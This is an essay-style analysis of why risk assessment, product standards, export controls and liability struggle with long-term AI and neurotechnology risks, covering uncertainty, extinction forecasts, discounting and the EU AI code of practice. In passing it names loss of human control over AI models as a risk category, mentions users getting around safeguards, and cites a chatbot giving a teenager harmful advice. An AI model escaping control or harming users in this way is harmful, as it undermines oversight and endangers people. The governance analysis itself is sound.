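# Limits of risk assessment, product standards, export controls and liability for long-term technology risks

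## The four instruments and the argument against them

Governments control technology mostly with four instruments: risk assessment, product standards, export controls and liability. Lawmakers developed them largely for physical goods such as chemicals, appliances, weapons and vehicles. In 2018 Winickoff and Pfotenhauer argued that they suit newer technologies badly when the most important effects are slow, far-reaching and hard to predict. Their chapter appeared in the science and innovation outlook of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies. The idea has since gained political support. In April 2024 science ministers endorsed an OECD framework for "getting ahead" of technology, after sudden advances in artificial intelligence (AI) alarmed them, according to the news service Science|Business. Whether the argument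 holds depends on what each instrument examines and when it takes effect.

### Risk assessment

A risk assessment identifies hazards and estimates how likely and how severe their harm is, so that someone can decide what is acceptable. In the United States, for example, companies may not sell a pesticide, with narrow exceptions, until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it. The process begins when a company applies to register a new active ingredient, a new product or a new use for an existing pesticide. The company also supplies most of the evidence. EPA's *About Pesticide Registration* explains that the applicant must provide data from studies that follow the agency's testing guidelines.

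The agency's scientists then work through four steps, which EPA's *Assessing Human Health Risk from Pesticides* describes. They ask whether the substance can harm people at all, relying largely on animal studies that the manufacturers have had independent laboratories carry out. They work out how the harm varies with the dose and convert the animal doses into human ones. They estimate how much of the substance people meet in food, in water, at home and at work. Finally they combine these findings into an overall judgement and record the assumptions behind it. The agency reduces the logic to one line:

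risk = toxicity × exposure

Under this formula, a substance carries no risk if it is harmless or if nobody is exposed to it. Assessors add safety margins because animals differ from people and people differ from one another. The law requires a further tenfold margin, where necessary, to protect infants and children.

The procedure covers harm that takes decades to appear, since the agency examines cancer and reproductive disorders as well as skin irritation. But chemists have finished designing the molecule by the time an application arrives, so the agency can decide only whether people may use it and, if so, where, how and in what amounts. The agency must review each registration at least once every 15 years, but this deadline can be extended. EPA (2023) announced that it had four more years, until October 2026, to finish its reviews of pesticides registered before October 2007.

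### Product standards

A product standard is a written technical specification for a product or the process of making it. Meeting the standard may be a required or an optional way to show that the product complies with the law. BS 1363 is the standard for the ordinary British electrical plug. *The Plugs and Sockets etc. (Safety) Regulations 1994*, as originally made, required a "notified body", an officially recognised testing organisation, to approve each type of plug. When a manufacturer applied, the body inspected or tested samples. It had to satisfy itself that the type conformed to BS 1363 and that the manufacturer's normal production would continue to conform. A sample that failed a type test counted as a failure even if BS 1363 would have accepted a successful retest.

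The body could also approve an unconventional plug that did not meet the standard if its construction gave an equivalent level of safety against death and injury. Approval lasted at most seven years, during which the manufacturer had to report any change to the plug.

Such testing comes late, once there are samples to test. The specification influences design earlier, because the next designer starts from its requirements. But engineers cannot write a specification for a new kind of product until they understand the product well enough. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer add that a design becomes harder to displace once a standard has fixed it, and that the technical choices in standards include social ones. Their example is the aeroplane seat, whose dimensions are based on standardised body measurements and so disadvantage passengers who do not match them.

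### Export controls

An export control requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology reach certain countries, users or uses. Governments coordinate controls on missile parts through the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of countries that share guidelines and a common list. Category I of the list contains complete delivery systems, such as rockets that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, and their main subsystems. The MTCR's handbook (2017) places propulsion components in Category II. MTCR partners undertake to exercise restraint over every listed item, military or dual-use, and to judge transfers case by case.

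National authorities issue the licences. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security handles commercial items with military uses and some less sensitive military items. The exporter of a valve that would fit a rocket engine, for example, must work out whether the shipment needs a licence based on the valve's technical characteristics, the destination, the end user and the end use. Gifts and temporary shipments count as exports, and so does releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country. Only a small share of American exports needs a licence. The evidence consists of a specification and what the exporter knows about the customer, and nobody has to show that a particular shipment would cause harm.

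An export control takes effect when a technology is transferred, whatever stage of development it has reached. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) covers know-how as well as hardware, so a licence can be necessary while a missile is still in development. Such controls usually exclude basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. Export controls can therefore apply early, but they restrict who may have a technology and do not govern its design.

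### Liability

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, based either on fault or, under strict liability, on no fault at all. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a driver sued over a steering assembly that had struck his head in a head-on collision. The design had not caused the crash, but he argued that it had made his injuries worse, and a federal appeals court allowed the claim. Rose-Ackerman, in *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, reads the case as an example of courts filling a gap, because the judges held that the ordinary legal standard of reasonableness could serve "until the legislature imposes higher standards".

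A liability case starts with a victim's complaint and involves private parties and a judge rather than a regulator. The victim needs evidence of an injury and of a causal link to the product. If the claim rests on fault, the victim also needs evidence that the maker took too little care. Liability applies case by case, after a product has been sold and someone has been injured.

In *Smart Instrument Mixes to Deal with Legal but Unhealthy Products and Services*, Faure, Visscher and Weber contrast safety regulation, in which the government sets a level of care in advance, with liability, in which the prospect of a lawsuit after harm occurs gives producers a reason to take care beforehand. Under strict liability, the producer chooses its precautions, knowing that it will pay for any harm they fail to prevent. Under a fault rule, a court decides afterwards how much care was enough. Under either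 rule, a judgment against one car company may lead another to change the design of a steering column.

### General-purpose AI and neurotechnology

Two technologies serve as test cases for the argument. The first is the general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The best-known kind is the large language model, which learns from very large amounts of text to produce language and computer code. The same model may draft contracts, write software and summarise patients' records, and the company that trained it may not know which of these tasks it is used for. A pesticide application specifies the crop, the amount and the timing of use, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent of the crop. Its makers and regulators may also be late to discover what it can do. OECD's *Shaping technology development through anticipation and governance* described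 generative AI as having a "sweeping functionality" that "took many by surprise".

Neurotechnology comprises devices and methods that record from, or act on, the brain and nervous system. *Brain-computer interfaces and the governance system* (García and Winickoff, 2022) focuses on one branch, brain-computer interfaces. A basic brain-computer interface has a sensor that captures a brain signal, a computer that decodes it and a component that controls an external device. Some definitions also include devices that stimulate the nervous system. Under these broader definitions, the most widely known example is the cochlear implant, used by more than 700,000 people with hearing damage. Implants require surgery but give a stronger signal than headsets and headbands, which pick up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). Some companies sell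 these headsets and headbands for gaming.

Which rules apply depends heavily on what the maker says the device is for. A medical device generally needs approval before sale and monitoring afterwards. A gaming headset often falls under consumer protection law alone, which demands less proof of safety and quality. García and Winickoff report that in some jurisdictions a manufacturer may be able to avoid the medical rules by declaring that its product has no medical purpose. The European Union has narrowed this gap by extending its 2017 Medical Devices Regulation to certain non-medical brain stimulators, though some devices that only record brain activity remain outside it. The EU has not written a separate law for brain-computer interfaces, which still come under that regulation. The European Institute of Bioethics' *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain-Computer Interfaces* cites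 this as grounds for reform.

### The OECD argument

Winickoff and Pfotenhauer start from the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown but hard to change by the time they are known. They write that in such conditions the traditional instruments "tend to narrowly focus on immediate or readily quantifiable consequences" or take effect after developers have made the key design decisions.

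In the AI example, governments might subject research to classification, performance standards, estimates of economic gains and losses, and export controls, but the long-term implications for populations, health systems, business and society would remain unpredictable. In neurotechnology, regulators already test implants and brain-computer interfaces for safety and efficacy, but those tests "may not address long-term ethical questions about human agency and mental privacy". A device could work exactly as specified and still leave its user unsure whether an action was their own, or give a company a lasting record of their brain activity.

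Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each of the four instruments looks at immediate or quantifiable consequences, or acts after the key design decisions.
2. Important effects of technologies such as AI and neurotechnology are long-term, fundamental, widespread and uncertain. (An effect is fundamental when it changes something on which other judgements of harm rest, such as human agency or mental privacy.)
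3. Such effects therefore escape the instruments.
4. So governance must also work earlier, while researchers and companies are still shaping the technology.

The "or" in Premise 1 matters because an instrument can be narrow or late without being both. Pesticide assessment comes after the molecule has been designed, but it covers cancers that would appear decades later. A control on missile know-how can apply before anyone has built the missile, but it covers only where the know-how goes and what the recipient will do with it. A lawsuit over a car comes after the crash, but the court may hear about a kind of harm that no regulator had thought to measure. The repairs also differ, since a narrow instrument needs a wider set of questions and a late one needs to start sooner.

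The pesticide case shows that premise 3 does not follow from the word "long-term" alone. Assessors can estimate the risk of a cancer that develops far in the future because they have a dose, a response and an estimate of exposure. They could not do this for an effect that nobody can measure or give a probability, so premise 2 depends mostly on the words "fundamental" and "uncertain". Lateness matters most when the technology has become hard to change by the time the instrument applies. If a regulator can still easily withdraw or alter the product, the main drawback of waiting is the harm that occurs in the meantime.

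Premise 4 also assumes that people who intervene earlier would recognise the effects that the instruments miss. The AI example casts doubt on this, because if nobody can predict the long-term consequences of AI, nobody can predict them in the laboratory either. David Guston, a scholar of science policy who contributed a box to the chapter, answers that anticipation means asking about several plausible futures without forecasting which will come. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer do not want to discard the old instruments. Their own remedies include standard-setting, provided that it brings public values into the design stage, and OECD's *Emerging technology governance* (2023) still describes regulation as "no doubt one component" of the task.

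Winickoff and Pfotenhauer's 2018 text offers little proof of its premises, so each needs testing. They write cautiously that the instruments "tend to" have these defects, and conclude only that the instruments "might be ineffective for addressing key issues in a timely manner". They do not survey how the four instruments have performed, and they cite no source for the AI example. For neurotechnology they cite two OECD reports, one of which, Garden and Winickoff's *Issues in neurotechnology governance*, summarises a two-day expert consultation in Washington in September 2017. In 2022 García and Winickoff hedged the claim further, writing that the instruments "may" fall short "in some jurisdictions". They attributed the view that certain frameworks neglect long-term concerns to "received opinion", and acknowledged that their own regulatory review relied mostly on secondary sources.

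## Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The second premise of the OECD argument is that important effects of AI and neurotechnology are uncertain, but "uncertain" can mean several things. An insurer does not know which houses will burn next year but knows roughly how many will. Nobody has comparable knowledge of whether humanity will survive advanced AI, and some effects of AI may not yet have occurred to anyone. Risk assessment suits the insurer's problem, so the strength of the premise depends on how many long-term effects resemble that problem.

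### Risk and uncertainty

The distinction between risk and uncertainty goes back to the American economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which uses "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Under risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with house fires. An insurer can then pool thousands of houses and charge each owner a share of the expected loss. Under uncertainty, nobody can form such a group because the situation is too unusual.

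Knight also weakened his own distinction between risk and uncertainty. He wrote that when someone faces a single, isolated decision, whether the odds are measurable makes no difference to how they act. They form an opinion about the odds and act on it as they would on any other odds. Knight thought hardly any decision is so isolated, since errors in one case tend to offset errors in another, but he made an exception for choices that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake. Human extinction fits that exception well, so on Knight's account a government worried about it would have to act on its best opinion of the odds, however weak the basis.

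### Stirling's four states

In *Keep it complex*, Stirling (2010) argues that scientific advisers treat too many problems as risks, and he adds two further states, ambiguity and ignorance. His scheme is a two-by-two matrix. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* describes its dimensions as how much people know about the possible outcomes and how much they know about the likelihood of each. The table places one effect of AI and one of neurotechnology in each cell.

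| State | Possible outcomes | Probabilities | AI | Neurotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Known | Well founded | Errors by a model that transcribes medical dictation | Infection after cochlear implant surgery |
| Uncertainty | Known | Not well founded | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Tissue damage decades after a brain implant |
| Ambiguity | Disputed | Well founded | People leaving everyday decisions to AI | Companies keeping recordings of users' brain activity |
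| Ignorance | Partly unknown | Not well founded | Abilities and uses that nobody has foreseen | Side effects that nobody has thought to look for |

The estimates for the entries under risk come from large groups of similar cases. A hospital can compare thousands of transcripts with the recordings, and surgeons have fitted hundreds of thousands of cochlear implants. The estimates hold only while conditions stay the same. If the hospital changes the model or uses it for another language, the old error rate may no longer apply.

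Extinction is a clear enough outcome, but there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. There are some cases of tissue damage from brain implants, but too few people have lived with a modern implant for several decades to calculate a long-term frequency. Tissue damage could move into the risk row as doctors follow patients for longer, whereas data on extinction would come too late to be useful.

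Ambiguity is mainly a dispute over what kind of outcome a technology produces, rather than how likely that outcome is. People already ask AI models what to write, buy and cook, which one person sees as a loss of agency and another as a convenience like a calculator. Similarly, a stored recording of someone's brain activity from a headset may or may not violate their privacy if nobody ever decodes it. Stirling describes ambiguity as disagreement over how to frame the options, benefits and harms. Advisers can reach different answers from the same evidence if some ask whether a technology is safe and others ask whether it is worse than what we have now.

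Examples of ignorance can only come from the past, because an effect is no longer unknown once someone names it. Stirling cites the halogenated hydrocarbons, chemicals that seemed inert and harmless until scientists realised they were damaging the ozone layer. Doctors began using deep brain stimulation for movement disorders and later reported mania and impulsive behaviour in some patients. Researchers trained language models to predict text, then found that the models could also translate and write code.

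The boundaries between the four cells are not sharp, and one technology usually has effects in all of them. The matrix is still useful because the remedies differ. More data can turn uncertainty into risk but will not resolve a disagreement about values. For uncertainty, Stirling recommends setting out optimistic and pessimistic interpretations separately, each with its assumptions, and perhaps choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For ignorance, he suggests asking how easily society could reverse course, and whether it should pursue several technologies at once in case one disappoints. These questions lead towards the precautionary principle.

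Officials often object that they need one answer. When Stirling and colleagues mapped the views of leading advisers on genetically modified crops in 1999, civil servants told him the results would be "absolutely no use" in practice, but the cabinet minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them. Stirling also points to the Bank of England, whose interest-rate committee publishes its members' differing recommendations and still sets a rate. The comparison is somewhat favourable to his argument, because the committee meets every few weeks and can correct a mistake at the next meeting.

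### The Bayesian objection

Many statisticians hold that every event has a probability. The classic statement of this view is Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet a short list of consistency conditions acts as if they had given every event a probability and were maximising expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by those probabilities.

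A person's choices between bets can reveal the probability she assigns to an event. Suppose an official can bet, for the same prize, either that a brain implant will fail within 30 years or that she will draw a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she prefers the urn when it holds 21 red balls and the implant when it holds 19, she puts the probability of failure at about 20 per cent. A regulator who declines to state any probability must still approve or reject the implant, and that decision implies a judgement about how likely it is to fail. On this view, Knight's "uncertainty" is only a probability held with little confidence.

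In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg replied with a different urn. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If R, B and Y are the probabilities of the three colours, these choices imply:

- R > B
- B + Y > R + Y, and therefore B > R

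No set of probabilities satisfies both lines. People seem to prefer whichever bet has odds they know. (Ellsberg called the missing information "ambiguity", but in Stirling's terms it is uncertainty, since everyone knows the three possible colours.)

Savage's followers can answer that these people are making a mistake. Ellsberg reported that some of them kept to their choices even after seeing the conflict. His experiment cannot settle how people ought to choose, but it makes it hard to dismiss the difference between measured and guessed probabilities as a matter of wording.

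A regulator can accept Savage's theorem and still lack a usable risk estimate. If an agency refuses a licence, the company may challenge the decision, so the agency needs an estimate that a second competent team would roughly reproduce from the same evidence. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, one of the most mature fields of quantitative risk comparison. Many of the studies gave narrow error ranges or none, yet results across the 63 differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. The STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* adds that interested parties have strong incentives to choose assumptions that produce the number they want.

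### Forecasts of extinction from AI

The best-known attempt to quantify the risk of extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular threats, such as AI or nuclear war, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked in teams, argued with one another and competed for prizes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, this was supposed to lead the two groups to agree on good estimates, but it did not.

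*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes at 6 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians in the full report by Karger and colleagues (2023) were 3 per cent for experts and 0.38 per cent for superforecasters, roughly an eightfold difference.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a follow-up limited to AI, with participants who disagreed even more. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI spent April and May 2023 looking for the sources of their disagreement. At the end, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's was 20 per cent. That autumn, Grace and colleagues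 asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was, and the median answer was 5 per cent.

All these estimates predate the AI systems of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall, which gives little reason to trust one group over the other. Both underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Accuracy on three-year questions is also weak evidence of skill at forecasting the year 2100.

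This disagreement matters only for some decisions. With a world population of 8 billion, a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and a 3 per cent chance to 240 million. A government that accepted either figure would have reason to spend heavily on prevention. But if a law required companies to stop developing AI once the chance of extinction passed 1 per cent, they would have to stop under the experts' median estimate but not under the superforecasters'. The estimates can support a general case for action, but they are too unstable to base a legal threshold on.

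### Discounting

An agreed probability may still count for little if the harm lies far in the future. Economists usually give future costs and benefits less weight than present ones, a practice called discounting. A loss L that occurs in t years, at an annual discount rate r, has a present value of:

L / (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 7 per cent, a loss of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth about $1.2 billion today. At 3 per cent it is worth $52 billion, and at 2 per cent $138 billion, about 120 times the value at 7 per cent. The estimates of extinction risk from AI in the 2022 tournament differed only eightfold, so the choice of discount rate can matter far more than which forecasters a government believes.

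The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells US agencies which discount rates to use when they analyse a regulation. The default fell from 10 per cent in the earliest guidelines to 7 per cent in 1992, according to Cordes (2026) in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. In Circular A-4, issued in 2003, OMB asks agencies for two calculations, at 7 and at 3 per cent.

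John Graham, who ran the office responsible for the circular at the time, explains in *Valuing the Future* (2007) that the 7 per cent rate represents the average pre-tax return on private investment, which a regulation may displace. The 3 per cent rate represents how consumers trade present against future spending, measured by after-tax returns on savings. Analysts often cannot tell whether a rule will reduce investment or consumption, so they present both results. When effects fall on later generations, agencies must also discuss the ethics, and they may add a calculation at a rate below 3 per cent but above zero.

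In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced the circular. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024. Its default rate was 2 per cent, falling gradually to 1.1 per cent for very distant effects. President Trump's executive order of 31 January 2025, printed in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directed OMB to restore the 2003 text. OMB did so in February, and agencies have gone back to 7 and 3 per cent. To track whether deregulation is saving money, OIRA, the part of OMB that reviews regulations, uses 7 per cent alone (*Accounting Methods under EO 14192*). The interest rates that OMB (2026) published in March are for other purposes, such as deciding whether to lease or buy, and do not apply to regulatory analysis.

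The return to older rates had some economic justification. Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, favoured a lower default than 7 per cent but thought the draft's 1.7 per cent falsely precise. That figure also drew on years when central banks had deliberately held interest rates down. He suggested about 3 per cent, with alternatives from 2 up to 4 or 5. Britain uses a different method to reach its 3.5 per cent. It multiplies expected economic growth (2 per cent) by a measure of how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they grow richer (1.0), then adds a rate of pure impatience (1.5 per cent).

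The economist Martin Weitzman also developed a technical argument in the 1990s for using lower discount rates over long periods. If the correct rate is equally likely to be 7 or 2 per cent, the average of the two present values in the example above is about $70 billion, which corresponds to a single rate of 2.7 per cent. The midpoint rate of 4.5 per cent would give only $12 billion. The lower rate accounts for nearly all of the average because discounting at 7 per cent over a century leaves almost no present value. Cordes accepts that this reasoning has support but warns that the resulting schedule of rates is very sensitive to what analysts assume about the uncertainty.

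The usual justification for discounting fails for extinction. An investment of $1.2 billion today at 7 per cent a year would grow to more than $1 trillion in a century, enough to compensate the people who suffer the loss. But compensation is possible only if someone makes the investment and people are left to receive it.

### Catastrophes in the tail

Weitzman made a more radical argument in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He claimed that the most extreme outcomes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis even when they are very unlikely. The argument, which he called the "dismal theorem", has three steps.

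1. Money matters more to people as they get poorer. If a catastrophe reduces consumption to a fraction e^(−x) of its normal level, where a larger x means a greater loss, the value of an extra dollar rises in proportion to e^(ηx). The number η measures aversion to risk.
2. People have seen few or no catastrophes, so they are unsure how widely the possible losses are spread. Once analysts allow for that doubt, the probability of an extreme loss shrinks slowly as x grows, roughly like 1/x^k for some number k. Statisticians call this a fat tail. In the familiar bell curve, the probability shrinks much faster.
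3. To find the expected value of protecting a dollar of future consumption, analysts multiply e^(ηx) by the probability of x and add up the results over all x. With a bell curve the sum is finite. With a fat tail it is infinite, because e^(ηx) grows faster than 1/x^k shrinks.

Discounting does not solve the problem, since an infinite sum divided by any discount factor is still infinite. Weitzman did not conclude that society should spend everything on prevention. Analysts can make the sum finite by assuming a limit on how bad a catastrophe can be, for example by putting a value on the survival of civilisation. But the result then depends mostly on that limit, which they know very little about.

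William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. It requires the value of a dollar to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would give up almost all its income to remove a vanishingly small chance of extinction, and no actual society behaves like that. The tail must also be fat enough, which the evidence may not support. People can also learn, and in Nordhaus's climate modelling a catastrophe required strong warming, very severe damage and governments that kept failing to act as bad news arrived.

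Nordhaus's argument about infinity is stronger than Weitzman's, but even a finite tail can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Nordhaus's point about learning depends on how quickly the harm develops. It applies well to a slow loss of skills or privacy, which people could notice and correct, but poorly to an AI catastrophe that unfolded within weeks. Nobody has measured the shape of the tail for AI, so Weitzman's argument is a reason to examine extreme outcomes but doesn't establish how much to spend on them.

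### Unquantified and unquantifiable effects

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) separates effects that cannot be quantified from those that have not been quantified yet by asking whether assessors can define the question well. A question is well defined, roughly, when people can agree in advance on what they would have to observe to answer it. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* describes uncertainty about a question that assessors cannot define well as "literally unquantifiable". If they can define the question but cannot judge the size of the uncertainty, the obstacle is the evidence available to them at that time.

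By this test, tissue damage decades after an implant is merely unquantified, and monitoring patients over the long term would supply the missing figures. Whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is also a well-defined question. Forecasters have answered it many times, but their answers are too far apart and nobody can test them in time.

Losses of agency and mental privacy cannot be quantified while people disagree about what counts as a loss. Researchers could measure parts of them, such as the share of implant users who are sometimes unsure whether an action was their own, but someone would still have to decide how much doubt is acceptable and how to weigh it against being able to move a paralysed arm. Adding up individual opinions does not avoid that decision. Graham cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining people's rankings into one social ranking meets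 even a few basic conditions of fairness and logic.

Unforeseen effects are unquantifiable in a stricter sense. An assessor can guess how often new technologies bring serious surprises, but cannot test for a particular effect or estimate its cost until someone discovers it. The OECD argument is therefore strongest for disputed and unforeseen effects and weaker for effects that are merely slow, although a 7 per cent discount rate can give even a well-measured slow effect almost no weight in the calculation.

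Governments can also choose not to count benefits they know how to calculate. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that EPA is ending its long-standing practice of calculating the economic value of better health when it sets air pollution limits.

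## Risk assessment of AI models and brain devices

The four steps that EPA follows for pesticides come from the 1983 report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually called the Red Book, by a committee of the US National Research Council. The steps are hazard identification, dose-response assessment, exposure assessment and risk characterisation. The committee wanted agencies to keep the scientific question of how large a risk is separate from the political question of what to do about it. It also recognised that nobody could observe how many human cancers a trace of a chemical would cause, so assessors had to extrapolate from rats given much higher doses. It therefore recommended that agencies agree on standard assumptions for such cases and write them down, but assessors of AI have no comparable set of assumptions.

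### The four steps applied to an AI model

To identify the hazards of a general-purpose model, assessors would have to know what it can do, what other software people will connect it to and what they will ask it to do. Long lists of possible harms exist, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) starts from a collection of 1,725 documented risks, most of which fit into 24 groups. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning that such lists can look more complete than they are. Databases of past incidents are also incomplete because they depend on voluntary reports, and they over-represent events that attracted publicity.

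Engineers often search for hazards in chemical plants with a hazard and operability study. A team goes through the process part by part and asks, for example, what would happen if a pipe had no flow, or more or less than planned. The team is looking for departures from what the designers intended. This method is hard to apply to a language model because the developers had no particular answer in mind for most of the requests the model will receive.

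In the dose-response step, the "dose" of AI could mean how capable the model is. Just as a toxicologist plots tumours against milligrams, an assessor would plot successful cyberattacks against the model's score on a hacking test. The dose could also mean how much one person uses the model. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers test many safeguards on short exchanges, although some of the worst harm builds up slowly. They cite a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after months of separate conversations in which ChatGPT had given him harmful advice. Tests of single exchanges could have missed this pattern.

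Counting the people exposed to AI systems is easier than finding out how they are exposed. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. Assessors also need to know what people use the systems for. A few companies publish broad, anonymised statistics, and researchers rely on surveys and voluntary reports for the rest. The people at risk may not be users, since victims of AI-written scams have usually never used the model involved. The report found that such scams are well documented but that systematic data on how common and serious they are remain limited. Governments are poorly placed to collect these data. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had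 reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

EPA can multiply toxicity by exposure in the last step, risk characterisation, because both concern one substance and a limited set of illnesses. An AI model may cause financial losses, deaths, discrimination and a loss of trust in public information, and there is no agreed way to add these together. Developers often avoid the problem by estimating "marginal" risk, the extra risk compared with a baseline such as their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If a company accepts any model that is no more than 10 per cent riskier than the one before, the risk can double in about seven releases without any of them breaking the rule.

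### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms the models could cause. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a voluntary way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer, but Meta refused.

A provider first identifies the risks. Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. It then analyses each risk by gathering existing information, testing the model, developing scenarios in which harm could occur, estimating likelihood and severity, and monitoring the model after release. The provider may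 express the estimate as a word such as "moderate", a pairing such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of percentages and euros.

The provider decides whether to accept the risk by defining tiers in advance, mainly in terms of what the model can do, and checking which tier the model has reached. It must leave a safety margin for abilities that the tests missed, for improvements after the assessment and for safeguards that users get around. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider has to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. It explains its decision in a report to the European Commission's AI Office.

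This procedure answers part of the OECD argument. It starts earlier than a pesticide assessment, because providers run lighter evaluations at set points during development. It also accepts verbal estimates and covers loss of control, which is hard to quantify. Its main weakness is that the provider decides how much risk is acceptable. American aviation regulators require that a failure which would prevent safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, according to Ziosi and colleagues. The code contains no such figures, so two companies can assess similar models, follow the code and reach opposite decisions.

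Under the code, providers should also divide responsibility for risk among their staff. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Assigning these roles could prevent a danger from going unaddressed because everyone thought it was someone else's job, but it does not show the person in charge how large the danger is.

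### Company frameworks

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds. The company tests whether a model can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, break into a well-defended network or carry out AI research, and strengthens its safeguards if the model can.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for its latest models, covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. According to its conclusions, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold in the other two categories. OpenAI released the model with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. In OpenAI's framework, reaching a threshold does not by itself stop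 a release, and the outcome depends on how well the safeguards work.

Capability is also an imperfect measure of risk. The harm a model causes depends on who has access to it, what they want and how well their targets can defend themselves. A powerful model behind good safeguards may do less damage than a weaker one that anyone can download and modify. Ziosi and colleagues add that company frameworks often leave out the safety margins that the EU code requires. They also say that capability tests are poorly suited to risks such as discrimination, which may depend more on how an employer uses a model than on what the model can do.

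Outside assessors could correct some of these faults, but companies control what the assessors see and publish. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but without the evidence other experts cannot check METR's reasoning, which is how they would normally find a mistake in a risk assessment.

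### Numerical models of AI risk

Some researchers have tried to express AI risk in numbers, much as engineers do for nuclear plants. Murray and colleagues, most of them at the French non-profit SaferAI, set out a method in 2025. They choose a specific scenario, such as a criminal group that attacks small companies with ransomware, and break it into steps. They estimate how often each step succeeds without AI, then use a model's scores on hacking tests to estimate how much AI help would change it. In simplified form, the calculation is:

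expected yearly loss = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × loss per successful attack

Small changes to each factor have a large combined effect. If AI raised all four by 50%, the expected loss would be about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

Barrett and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts and language models acting as experts supplied ranges for each factor. A computer then repeatedly drew values from those ranges to produce a distribution of losses. The results suggested faster, more effective attacks on more targets, though the reasons varied by type of attack.

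Errors multiply, as effects do. Suppose each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, but the final figure could still be about nine times too high or too low. If they all run in the same direction, it could be wrong by a factor of 81. Such a model is still useful because critics can see which factor they disagree about and collect better data on it. Ransomware is also a favourable case because police and insurers have years of records from before attackers had AI, a baseline that does not exist for a loss of control over an AI system.

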